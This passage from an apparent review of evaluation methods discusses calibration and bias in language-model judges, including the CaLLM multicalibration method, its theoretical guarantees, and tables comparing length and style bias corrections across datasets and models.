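A judge's confidence is calibrated if, for example, people agree with it 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. But a judge can be calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose a judge is 80% confident on 200 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 100 of them. People agree with it on 65 of those 100 pairs and on 95 of the other 100. Its confidence is right on average, but 15 points too high when it prefers the longer answer and 15 points too low when it prefers the shorter one.

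*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which requires confidence to be accurate within many groups at once. It defines the bias in a group as

largest value, over bands of confidence, of |how often people chose the first answer − the judge's average confidence in it|

The CaLLM method turns both answers into embeddings and takes the difference between them. It uses pairs that people have already judged to learn where the language model judge's confidence is systematically wrong. It then adjusts the confidence on new pairs without calling the judge again, and this can change the verdict.

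CaLLM can sometimes correct biases that nobody has specified in advance. The researchers proved a limit on the bias left in a group, which depends on how well the embeddings capture the group and the judge's errors. Substantial bias can remain only if the embeddings capture neither well. Suppose a judge always gives 50% confidence, while people choose the first answer 60% of the time in one half of the pairs and 40% in the other. If the embeddings can't distinguish the halves, the judge looks calibrated overall but is 10 percentage points off in each half. Telling CaLLM which group each pair belongs to fixes this.

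A second result gives a minimum gain in accuracy:

gain ≥ average of |2 × new confidence − 1|, counting unchanged verdicts as zero − an allowance for remaining calibration error

If CaLLM changes 10% of verdicts and its new confidence in them averages 70%, the first term is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percentage points. The gain is guaranteed only if the remaining error is small enough, which is harder to ensure for rare groups.

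The table shows the results for Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta. Length error is the largest accumulated calibration error in any group defined by which answer is longer.

| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Length error: before | Length error: after | Length error: groups given | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 63% | 69% |
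| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 63% | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 64% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 86% | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 79% | 81% |

The gain was smallest on MT-Bench, which had the fewest labels. Platt scaling, a simpler correction that adjusts all confidences with the same curve, raised accuracy by only one or two points on each dataset. CaLLM's larger gains may not come entirely from removing bias, because it can also learn from the embeddings what kinds of answers people prefer.

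On most of these datasets, accuracy means matching human choices, so if people reward length too much, CaLLM will train the judge to do the same. Measuring accuracy this way also makes the comparison between CaLLM and length control unfair. Length control left an error of 13.2% on the Arena data, but it isn't meant to predict votes on answers of unequal length. *DIAL*, described in the previous section, also relies on human votes, but uses them to correct ratings of systems.

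*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adjusts a judge's finished scores according to how sensitive they are to formatting. In one test, the adjusted scores correlated 81% to 88% with the originals and varied less. The paper treats the smaller variation as evidence of less bias, but shrinking every score towards the average would also reduce variation, even if the judge still favoured formatted answers.

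### Results before and after correction

The table shows separately whether a correction weakened the effect of a cue, improved agreement with people, and made more verdicts correct, because improving one does not guarantee improving the others.

| Correction | Measure | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length budget (Zarei and colleagues) | Decided pairs won by the longer summary | 74% | 57% | Less length preference |
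| Standard format (*RealMath-Eval*) | Selected solutions misgraded by at least two points | 100% | 88.9% | Slightly more accurate scores |
| Reasoning prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 (Soumik) | Markdown score | 0.68 | 0.49 | Less style bias |
| Combined strategy, Claude Sonnet 4 (Soumik) | Markdown score | 0.68 | 0.73 | Slightly more style bias |
| Combined strategy, Claude Sonnet 4 (Soumik) | Agreement with MT-Bench votes | 58.0% | 69.5% | More agreement with people |
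| Combined strategy, Llama 3.3 70B (Soumik) | Accuracy on LLMBar | 66.5% | 53.5% | Fewer correct verdicts |
| Warning, Claude Opus 4.6 (Yin and colleagues) | Accuracy with citations on wrong answers | 78.8% | 90.6% | More correct verdicts |
| Self-review, Gemma 4 26B (Yin and colleagues) | Accuracy with longer wrong answers | 76.4% | 91.6% | More correct verdicts |
| Bias detector, Gemma 4 26B (Yin and colleagues) | Accuracy with formatted wrong answers | 91.2% | 88.6% | Fewer correct verdicts |
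| Reasoning mode, Qwen 3 4B (Jayarao and colleagues) | Verdicts kept when the wrong answer got longer | 73.9% | 83.5% | Steadier verdicts, perhaps mostly less noise |
| CaLLM, Chatbot Arena (*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*) | Length error relative to voters | 16.2% | 4.5% | Less bias relative to voters |
| CaLLM, Chatbot Arena (*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*) | Agreement with voters | 63% | 68% | More agreement with people |
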